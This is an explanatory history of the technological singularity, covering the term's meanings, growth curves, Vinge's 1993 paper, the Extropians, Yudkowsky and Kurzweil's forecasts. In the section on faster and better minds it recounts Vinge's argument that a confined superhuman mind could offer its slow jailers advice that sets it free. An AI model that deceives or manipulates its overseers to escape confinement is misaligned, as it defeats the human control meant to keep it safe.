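# The technological singularity: where the idea came from and whether change could become infinitely fast

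## What do people mean by the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes too fast for people to foresee or control. In the usual account, engineers build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, and so on, until people can no longer follow what is happening. Depending on the version, this takes anywhere from days to decades. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word "singularity" to technology in the 1950s, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made it famous. By 2026, several heads of AI companies were saying that the singularity had begun.

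People use the word "singularity" to mean different things. Someone who expects a singularity may expect progress to keep speeding up, forecasts to become useless past a certain date, machines to take over their own improvement, or, in the popular version, change to become infinitely fast. A good argument for one of these claims may not support the others.

### From a formula to a black hole

A mathematical singularity is a point at which a formula stops giving a finite answer. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks from 1 toward 0. It is 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it has no value at x = 0. Whether anything in the world follows such a formula all the way to the singularity is a separate question.

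Physicists borrowed the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil writes in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the centre is in theory a point of zero size and infinite density, but that quantum mechanics does not allow infinite values, so the real density is only unimaginably large. Physicists often take such an infinity as a sign of where their model must break down, and Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recommends that anyone who models the growth of AI do the same.

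The event horizon surrounds the centre of a black hole, and not even light can escape from inside it. Nothing is infinite at the horizon, but it matters because an outsider cannot see past it.

Writers on technology often confuse a black hole's centre with its horizon. Vinge wrote in 1983 of a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", a line that the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman quotes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Vinge names the centre, but the impenetrability he describes is the distinguishing property of the horizon. Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay critical of Kurzweil, uses "singularity" for the threshold beyond which no information escapes. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that his metaphor had always been the horizon, and that "discussions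 of infinity are not relevant".

Even the horizon means different things to different writers. For Kurzweil it is something hard to see past. Klainerman, discussing Elon Musk's February 2025 remark that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", takes it as a point of no return. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is cited in Shivam's *AI singularity explained* (2026), had in mind that someone falling into a black hole may be unable to tell when they cross the horizon.

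The distinction matters because showing that nothing real can be infinite would refute only the sense of "singularity" that resembles the centre of a black hole, not the sense that resembles its horizon. In his conference paper *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg complains that the name has led people to assume that the idea must involve a mathematical infinity and so to dismiss it as unphysical.

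### Three schools that do not quite agree

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted serious discussion of the singularity into three schools. He separated each school's modest core claim from its strong one.

He called one school Accelerating Change. Its core claim is that technology helps create more technology, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. On this view, people who expect as much change in their lifetimes as in the recent past will underestimate it. The strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict when particular inventions will arrive. Kurzweil is the best-known advocate, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes Moore's law as his template for technology at large. Moore's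 law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, is the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. It describes one industry and is not a law of nature. Moore said in 2004 that "no exponential is forever", though he thought the end could be delayed.

The Event Horizon school comes from Vinge. Human brains produced all the technology of the last hundred thousand years, and the school's core claim is that once something smarter produces it, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". The strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with Deep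 Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, he argues, you would have to play chess as well as it did.

Being unable to predict what a smarter machine will do next does not always make the outcome unpredictable. A spectator who could never have guessed Deep Blue's next move could still have guessed that it would win. Vinge did not treat the future after the singularity as completely unpredictable either, since he went on to discuss what might follow, including human extinction.

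The Intelligence Explosion is the school of the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed the idea in 1965, and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can in turn produce greater intelligence, each gain helps to bring about the next. The strong claim is that this works like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence keeps rising until it meets the limits of physics. If the average were below one, the process would die out. At 0.9, for example, a single improvement would set off only about nine more in total.

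The mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build their more capable successors. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In Shivam's article, the term applies only to a machine that improves its successor with no human directing the work. People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is happening.

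Yudkowsky complained that writers mix the three schools together. The core claims support one another well enough, but the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. Nobody can make such a forecast if the strong Event Horizon claim is right. If the strong Intelligence Explosion claim is right, the forecast will be far too low, because the trend comes from a time when designers thought at the speed of human neurons, and the new AI designers would run at the speed of transistors.

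Kurzweil makes this type of forecast in his epilogue, where he predicts that a civilisation in 2099 will perform 10<sup>60</sup> calculations per second, compared with at most 10<sup>19</sup> for a human brain. He can fairly answer the objection about seeing past the horizon, since he only ever said that doing so was difficult. The other conflict is harder to resolve, because a curve fitted to what people achieved while they did the designing is weak evidence about what happens once they stop.

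### The longer list, and the infinite version

Sandberg's paper, which became a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), lists nine senses of the term. He agrees that the main groupings are acceleration, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion, but finds that some writers mean a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells combined into bodies, and others mean a crisis caused by too much complexity. One of the nine is the moment when growth is fastest and starts to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of a runaway. Yudkowsky dismissed this sense as a bare definition with no argument attached. Sandberg adds that people disagree about whether the singularity is an event or a long process, and whether it would happen to one system or to the whole economy.

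The last sense on his list is infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in a finite time. Many people learn this sense first. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, and that the function here is the rate of progress.

Hardly anybody in the field believes that change will literally become infinitely fast. Sandberg says that few, if any, find the idea plausible, with one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's theory about the final moments of a collapsing universe. Ord is not sure that anyone working on the subject expects it to happen. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls endless acceleration "merely a conceptual idealization". Kurzweil, who usually gets the credit for the popular version, wrote in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the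 first chapter of his book, that growth will look "essentially vertical" but will still be finite. In the epilogue he puts the limit at about 10<sup>90</sup> calculations per second for the entire universe, though he speculates that a civilisation able to colonise other universes might exceed any limit.

The idea of infinitely fast change comes partly from the name "singularity" and partly from an argument in which speed does become infinite. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls this the speed explosion and traces it to the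 AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. He thinks physics would stop it short of infinity, and he uses "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

### Four ways to grow

Much of the quarrel is about the shapes of curves, and four of them are enough to follow it.

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period, so every doubling takes equally long. Kurzweil illustrates it with lily pads that double every few days. When they cover less than one per cent of a lake, it looks safe, but seven doublings later they cover all of it. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, until the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. An S-curve starts out like an exponential, then slows and levels off at a limit, as the lily pads do when they run out of lake.

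In the table all four quantities start at 1 and stand at 2 in year 5.

| Year | Linear: adds 1 every 5 years | Exponential: doubles every 5 years | Hyperbolic: 10/(10 − t) | S-curve: limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 8.75 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | infinite | 3.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 16 | none | 7.4 |

The hyperbola doubles after 5 years, then after another 2.5, then after another 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. At t = 10 the formula divides by zero, just as 1/x does at x = 0. After that it gives negative numbers, which make no sense for a quantity like knowledge or computing power. The exponential reaches about a million in year 100 and is finite in every year.

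The exponential and the S-curve are within a tenth of each other in year 7.5, but by year 20 one is more than twice the other. Someone with only the early measurements, which contain the usual errors, could not tell which curve they followed. Ord points out that real exponential growth often turns out to have been the lower part of an S-curve, and that the same can happen with a hyperbola. He does not think this makes the hyperbola useless, because a model can be right for a long stretch and wrong at the end.

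He also describes super-exponential curves, which eventually overtake every exponential and which the four columns leave out. They include hyperbolas, but also some curves that never reach infinity on any date, so evidence that progress is faster than exponential is not by itself evidence of a singularity in the mathematical sense.

The difference between the exponential and the hyperbola also settles part of the argument between Kelly and Kurzweil. Kelly objected that an exponential looks the same from every point on it. The past always looks flat and the present steep, so the singularity is "always near". He is correct, and this undermines Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", because the knee moves whenever someone redraws the chart at another scale. Kurzweil conceded the mathematics but replied that the consequences differ along the curve. When the early internet grew from 10,000 machines to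 80,000, a few thousand scientists cared, but the same three doublings from 10 million changed the world. That seems a fair reply, but it makes the special date depend on a judgement about what counts as transformative, whereas the hyperbola's date follows from the curve itself.

### What each sense depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is a mind far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work; Chalmers suggests a gap at least as wide as the one between the cleverest human and a mouse. Reaching AGI would not by itself be a singularity, and Good's argument is needed to get from AGI to superintelligence. Mind uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer that then runs it. It comes up in discussions of the singularity because Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines,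 and because Chalmers takes it seriously as a way for humans to keep a place in a world of much more intelligent minds.

Each of these ideas has to be judged on its own evidence. Whether change could become infinitely fast depends on the equations used to describe it, and on whether anything physical could follow them to the end. The claim that change is accelerating depends on the historical record, as does any forecast that reads a year off a curve. The intelligence explosion depends on whether each round of self-improvement makes the next one quicker or larger, which cannot be determined from transistor counts. The merger of people and machines requires a method of copying a mind, and a reason to think that the copy is the same person.

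If nothing beyond the prediction horizon can be foreseen, it is hard to name an observation that would count against the idea, which is a reason to ask whether the singularity is a scientific forecast at all. The claim that the singularity has begun also depends on the sense of the word. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as Shivam reports. His claim is much easier to defend if he meant that progress is speeding up than if he meant Good's runaway loop.

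## Who first spoke of a singularity, and what did they predict?

The mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam talked of a singularity in human history some time before von Neumann's death in 1957, more than half a century before Altman's company was founded. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, predicted when it would happen, and Silicon Valley took up the idea after that. A few writers had come close to the idea much earlier without using the word.

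### Condorcet and Adams

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote his history of human progress while hiding from the revolutionary government, shortly before his death in 1794. Its last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, contains an early argument that progress speeds itself up. As people collect more facts, they also find simpler ways to classify and state them, so ordinary students can learn what once took a genius to discover. Machines usually lose speed when they gain force, but Condorcet thought that methods of discovery would gain "both the force and the rapidity" at once, even if human brains did not change. He also expected schooling to bring far more people into science, since by his estimate even the most enlightened countries educated hardly one in fifty of those with talent.

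In a more recent translation of *The Future Progress of the Human Mind*, Condorcet describes these causes acquiring "a constantly growing momentum" and people of the distant future knowing things "that we cannot even imagine". That is a mild version of Vinge's prediction horizon, but Condorcet set no date and expected no break. He predicted that people would live longer and reason better, and would still be in charge.

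The American historian Henry Adams (1904) estimated in *A Law of Acceleration* that the world's coal output, counted as useful power, had doubled about every ten years from 1840 to 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers by halving the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 steamer every ten years back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower, a figure he considered accurate enough. At this rate, he wrote, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power, and the human mind "would need to jump" to cope. However, doubling every ten years is exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. Adams also allowed that the mind might, like a vegetable, reach its limits of growth, in which case its growth would follow an S-curve.

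Adams made his next, stranger attempt in an essay dated 1 January 1909, which his brother published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). In it, he treated human thought as a substance that passes through phases, as ice turns to water and water to steam. He supposed that each phase lasts the square root of the number of years of the one before. The Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, had lasted 300 years, so the Electric Phase would last about 17 and the Ethereal Phase, in which thought deals only with itself, about four. That would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He also worked out a second date in case physicists thought the Mechanical Phase had another century to run.

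| Phase | If the Mechanical Phase ended in 1900 | If it ended in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 1600–1900 | 1600–2000 |
| Electric | 1900–1917 | 2000–2020 |
| Ethereal | 1917–1921 | 2020–2025 |

Fisher and Severini count Adams among the overlooked forerunners of the singularity and write that he predicted "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. Adams did use that phrase, but he was describing how steep his curve was across the whole twentieth century, and 2025 was only his fallback date. He also used "infinity" loosely. He gave successive phases the values 6, 36 and 1,296, so the next would be 1,296 squared, a finite value of about 1.7 million.

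The arithmetic gives no reason to find the date 2025 uncanny, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months gives an Electric Phase of five years instead of 17. Repeated square roots also never reach zero. In years, they go 300, 17, 4, 2, 1.4, 1.2 and so on toward one, which leaves room for endless further phases of about a year each. Adams reached an end only because he could not think of a phase beyond the Ethereal. He said he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing", and one of the outcomes he imagined was a very long stationary period.

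### What Ulam reported

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in Ulam's memorial article *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam, who had known von Neumann for 25 years, recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

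That sentence is the only record of the conversation. Ulam does not date it or say which of the two men used the word "singularity". Later accounts usually credit von Neumann, but the phrasing is Ulam's. Ulam (1957) told Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, that he had "written in haste" to meet a deadline and that the draft was still uncorrected, though he would have time to change it.

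In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is wilder than the singularity of 1/x. Near an essential singularity, a function of complex numbers varies so much that it comes as close as you like to every possible value. If Ulam chose the term with care, he was describing unpredictability more than infinite speed, but two words are weak evidence for that.

Von Neumann's other predictions help show how much weight his opinion should carry. Ulam says that most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were amazingly correct, but that after it ended he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately.

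Ulam's sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines, and Vinge thought that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, people would merely get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

### Vinge's problem with stories

Vinge (1944–2024) came to the subject as a science-fiction writer who could not show the thoughts of a character much cleverer than himself. In the 1960s he tried to sell a story about a superintelligent human, but the editor John W. Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

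Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry gives no earlier printed example. The column turned Campbell's objection into a claim about the real future. It argued that once people had created minds greater than their own, the world would pass beyond their understanding, so nobody could realistically extrapolate to an interstellar civilisation. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back far enough for the world to make sense. Fisher and Severini report that Vinge also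 wrote that the technical process leading to this change could not yet be predicted and was not important.

*Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a murder mystery, avoids the difficulty by leaving the event out. A few hundred people spend the decisive years inside force fields where time stands still. They emerge to find everyone else gone, and never learn for certain what happened. Vinge's later space operas divide the galaxy into Zones that limit how far technology can go, a device he described to Strange Horizons as "a very tunable restriction on progress".

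The word's meaning was already changing by then. Marc Stiegler's 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, credits the Singularity to "Vernor and Vinge" and defines it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. This definition leaves out the smarter minds and is much closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's column.

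### The 1993 paper

Vinge made his full case at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored in March 1993. He opened by predicting that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Vinge saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that was awake and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single mind. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since the others would remain open if one failed. But he also said that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware, so they could easily fail together.

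Vinge called the second and third routes intelligence amplification. He thought they would be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Even in 1993, he thought, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments, and suggested that the Internet might bring on the singularity first. He had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but one of his reviewers pointed out that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge came to suspect that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from animals that fought to survive.

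He also explained why smarter minds would make the next advance come sooner. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world, one generation at a time. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments much faster still would pull ahead of humans as humans had pulled ahead of animals. It could also work on designing a better mind, which would make the following step quicker again. This is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The analogy is good for problems that a mind can solve by thinking, but weaker for those that also depend on physical processes, since even a faster bridge designer has to wait for the concrete to set.

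Vinge thought that "our models must be discarded" because the minds driving progress would no longer be human. His paper is less clear about how fast the change would be. He allows that it might happen "in the blink of an eye", and cites a story by Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours, but he also says that developments people had thought were a million years away would probably arrive in the next century. He called the process an "exponential runaway", and his argument doesn't require change to become infinitely fast.

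#### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhumanity while arguing with Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist, who thought people could confine superhuman machines and safely use what they produced. Vinge replied that if you were locked in your house with only limited contact with the outside, and your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, you could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set you free. This would take a few years of your own time, but each of those years would be about half a minute for your jailers.

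Vinge called a mind that was much faster than a human one, but no better, weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind. He admitted that he could not say precisely what "better in kind" meant, so he used an analogy, asking whether a dog's mind run at enormous speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

He complained that most speculation assumed the weak kind, although he thought the strong kind was the better guide to life after the singularity. His claim about unpredictability depends on the strong kind, because a person with enough time could follow the reasoning of a mind that was merely fast, but a dog cannot follow a human's reasoning even with unlimited time. The strong kind would also exchange thoughts at very high bandwidth, and could copy and merge parts of itself.

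#### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He also expected safety rules built into the machine to fail, because a machine with strict rules would be less able than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous model.

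Fisher and Severini point out that this argument was new in 1993. Vinge had not mentioned competition in his column ten years earlier. The argument is strong against a ban by one country acting alone but much weaker against a joint ban that rivals can inspect, which Vinge did not discuss. The only ban he mentioned is the fictional one in Frank Herbert's *Dune*. He did think people would have some influence, because small things can trigger an avalanche and whoever starts it can choose some of the starting conditions, though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

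### Symptoms to watch for

The paper also lists signs that should appear as the singularity approaches, and anyone can try them out today.

Vinge expected machines to take over higher and higher-level jobs, until "true" technological unemployment arrived and only a small elite did productive work. Machines have moved into higher-level work, such as writing software. Unemployment caused by automation is harder to check, because a recession can produce the same labour statistics.

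Vinge also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, he found it easy to think of things that took decades to reach the public, but by 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months. He repeated the complaint to Salon (1999). Testing it would require a large, fair sample of ideas, with dates for when each first appeared and when it became generally accepted. Vinge had only his own impression, and he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

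Vinge thought other creative workers would come to face the same difficulties as science-fiction writers. Comic-book writers were already asking him how to create spectacular effects once ordinary tools could produce any image. Computer-generated images have since made their worry come true, but this would have happened without any superhuman mind, so it does not show whether a singularity is approaching.

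One prediction was that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace, and it has, as public statements by the heads of AI companies show. But this is poor evidence that a singularity is coming, because an idea can become popular without being right.

The last sign is the event itself, which nobody can check for in advance. Vinge expected it to surprise even the researchers involved, who would be adjusting a few parameters in a system whose earlier versions had been, in his word, "catatonic".

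The date is the most testable claim in Vinge's paper. The journalist Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. To avoid setting a moving target, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The novelist Bruce Sterling made fun of the prediction shortly before 2005, observing that the world was "still intelligible" and that the singularity had no business model, according to the Long Now Foundation's (2004) summary of his talk. That was true, but Vinge's prediction ran until 2030. The prediction is hard to judge because Vinge never said what would count as greater-than-human intelligence, and a machine can beat every human at some tasks but lose to a child at others.

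### If it does not happen

Vinge considered how his prediction could fail. Machine minds might be impractical, as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued, or the brain might be far more powerful than people assumed. He reported that at a 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute much more than most people believe, in which case the machines could be short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

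If that last group was right, Vinge expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. The world would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

When Vinge returned to the question, he saw software rather than hardware as the weak point. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) described a future in which the two reach an equilibrium and some programmers are relieved, perhaps naively, that they can finally do things right. He gave another talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Vinge (2007) said there that he still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He had agreed to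 discuss the alternative because long-term planning is pointless if a singularity is coming but matters a great deal if it isn't.

Vernor Vinge called a future without a singularity the Age of Failed Dreams. In this scenario, humans still write the software, and ever larger projects fail however much money their owners spend. A fully automatic air-traffic system, for example, sends a dozen aircraft to the same point. Customers stop paying for faster chips because no program can use them, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. In 2040, old technology enthusiasts in retirement homes are still asking why the singularity never came.

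These signs are much easier to check than those of 1993, because they concern ordinary things like project budgets and chip sales. So far, the predicted sequence of events has stopped near its start. Programs now write a good deal of software, and customers want the fastest chips they can get for neural networks. A singularity could still fail to arrive for other reasons, but this one looks ruled out for now.

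Vinge went on to describe three long-term futures without a singularity and drew each as a curve of technology against population. In A Return to MADness, nations under environmental stress return to a nuclear stand-off like that of the Cold War, and one "bad afternoon" leads to extinction. The Golden Age has a smaller, richer and better-educated population and much research into extending healthy life. The Wheel of Time is a cycle of disasters and recoveries, which Vinge found much more plausible than the Golden Age.

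In 1993 Vinge had named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result of the singularity. He later doubted that AIs would exterminate people, according to the Long Now Foundation's account of the evening, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). He thought they would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup intelligence that works without a network. He answered "About four hours" when someone asked how long the machines would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain.

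His main advice for futures without a singularity was to build self-supporting settlements away from Earth, so that one disaster could not kill everyone. At the time, launching a kilogram into low orbit cost $5,000 to $10,000, and he wanted people to reject any large crewed space programme that did not first aim to cut that price at least tenfold.

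## How did the idea spread through Silicon Valley?

Silicon Valley got the idea of the singularity from Ulam, Good and Vinge, none of whom worked there. The early uses of the term listed in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also include a 1996 novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod and *The Spike*, a 1997 book by the Australian Damien Broderick.

Silicon Valley mainly contributed money and an audience, mostly after 2005. Vinge had warned in 1993 that the human era would soon end, but within a few years enthusiasts were treating the singularity as a project that founders could join and investors could back.

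### A magazine and a mailing list

*Whole Earth Review*, a magazine from Sausalito, just north of San Francisco, helped spread the idea early on. It grew out of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas that Stewart Brand had started for the counterculture in 1968. Brand wrote that Vinge's singularity had "haunted" him since he read *Marooned in Realtime*. When he returned as guest editor of the Summer 1993 issue, he asked Vinge for an article. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject at the NASA symposium. He later sent a revised version, which the magazine published that winter as *Technological Singularity* (1993).

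Brand's introduction was more cautious than Vinge's article. He thought accelerating technology was already distorting institutions and expectations, whether or not an event horizon lay ahead, and a reader could agree with that without believing in superhuman minds. The contents list of Whole Earth Review (1993) shows that the neurobiologist William Calvin's "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition" came soon after Vinge's piece. Vinge himself warned that the posthuman era could be "pretty bad". The warning therefore reached the Bay Area intact, and any weakening of it came later.

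Vinge let anyone copy the magazine article for noncommercial purposes, provided they copied all of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec's university web pages carry Vinge's full text, and Kurzweil's website carries the NASA version as Vinge's *What is the Singularity?* (1993). By December 2002 the idea had reached *Esquire*, and the novelist Charlie Stross wrote in a mailing-list post, *Re* (2002), that *Whole Earth* was planning an entire issue on it.

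The Extropians took up the idea with more enthusiasm. They wanted to overcome human limits, including death, through technology. According to *The Extropian Creed*, Max More and T. O. Morrow produced just 50 copies of the first issue of their magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and an e-mail list followed in 1991. *The Subculture* describes a community that grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, with its own handshake and names. More, for example, was born Max O'Connor. The Observer (1995) found that the community's interests included Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, cryonics and comic books.

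The Extropians were based in Southern California. More's *Extropy Institute information* (1997) gives the group's address as Marina del Rey, near Los Angeles. Their link to the Bay Area was *Wired*, the San Francisco technology magazine, which profiled them in 1994. After the magazine's fourth-anniversary party, More wrote in *BOOK/SOC* that extropianism was well known around the offices and had "quite a few fans".

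The group was small, but its mailing list was influential. According to doc.surf, its members included Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. In September 1998, members spent two weeks arguing over whether people could understand posthuman minds at all.

More (2001) compiled a glossary, most of it from the early 1990s, that shows how the Extropians changed Vinge's idea. It credits Vinge with the word "singularity" but defines it as a time when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously". AI is only one of the technologies that might power this, alongside nanotechnology, neuroscience and perhaps uploading. Vinge expected greater minds than ours to drive the change, whereas in the glossary people transform themselves. The glossary also includes "disasterbation", a word for idly dwelling on possible catastrophes.

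### From believers to activists

An Extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believed in the Singularity. He did little with the word. Yudkowsky later asked him for it and redefined it to require activism.

Yudkowsky had been thinking about how to present the singularity since he was a teenager. In November 1996, the month of his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, he was discussing a form letter on the Extropian list and advised against using the word "Extropian" unless necessary, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". The quote is preserved in *Re*, a reply by Twirlip of Greymist (1996), whose pen name comes from a Vinge novel. Twirlip thought the singularity might be a poetic term, about as rigorous as "sunrise".

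Yudkowsky launched a separate list for Singularitarians in April 1999. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that members wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible" and would pool their time, brains, influence and money to do it. He noted that the Extropians had complained that none of the people talking had the resources to do anything. Because the movement had plenty of brains but little money, he would relax his standards to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. He wanted posts about business plans, seed funding and jobs.

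He also listed topics that members should discuss elsewhere, and the first was whether a future is desirable in principle. The list included ethics and philosophy too, with narrow exceptions. He had a practical reason, since the Extropian list already offered endless debate. But it meant that a community devoted to causing the singularity had set aside the question that worried Vinge most.

In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which defines a Singularitarian as "a friend of the Singularity". The definition included even people who thought the singularity meant drastic change from faster technology, without the greater-than-human intelligence that Vinge considered essential.

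The same year, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and he turned to what he called friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are reliably good for people. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005. So part of the movement had returned to Vinge's warning before the Valley's investors got involved, though it still hoped to build superintelligence.

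### Kurzweil's singularity

Ray Kurzweil, already a successful inventor, did more than anyone else to bring the idea to the general public. In 1976 he combined optical character recognition, which turns images of print into text, with speech synthesis in a machine that read books aloud to blind people. He later founded a company that made electronic keyboards, and received the US National Medal of Technology in 1999. His record didn't make his forecasts right, but it made him much harder to dismiss than the members of a mailing list.

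Kurzweil's first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, appeared in 1990. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) brought his forecasts to a wide readership, and a 2001 essay set out his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological change as a whole speeds up exponentially. He then published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. He expects machines to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell a computer from a person in conversation, and he expects the singularity in 2045. The 2024 book kept both dates.

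In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with $20,000 at stake. Unlike most forecasts in the field, this one has a fixed date and an agreed way of settling it, with several judges conducting long interviews.

The 2045 date comes from a calculation about hardware. Kurzweil estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10<sup>26</sup>. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. He assumes the world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000, so one year's new machines would perform 10<sup>35</sup> calculations per second, a billion times as many as all human brains together.

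The threshold of a billion is arbitrary. Kurzweil expected that by the early 2030s the machines built in one year would match all human brains, but he did not call that the singularity, because human abilities would not yet have changed profoundly enough. The exact threshold has little effect on the date, since his curve rises about a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. A threshold a thousand times lower would bring the date forward by only about four years. The date depends far more on how fast the curve rises. A billionfold rise takes about thirty doublings, which Kurzweil fits into roughly thirteen years. At one doubling every two years, it would take sixty.

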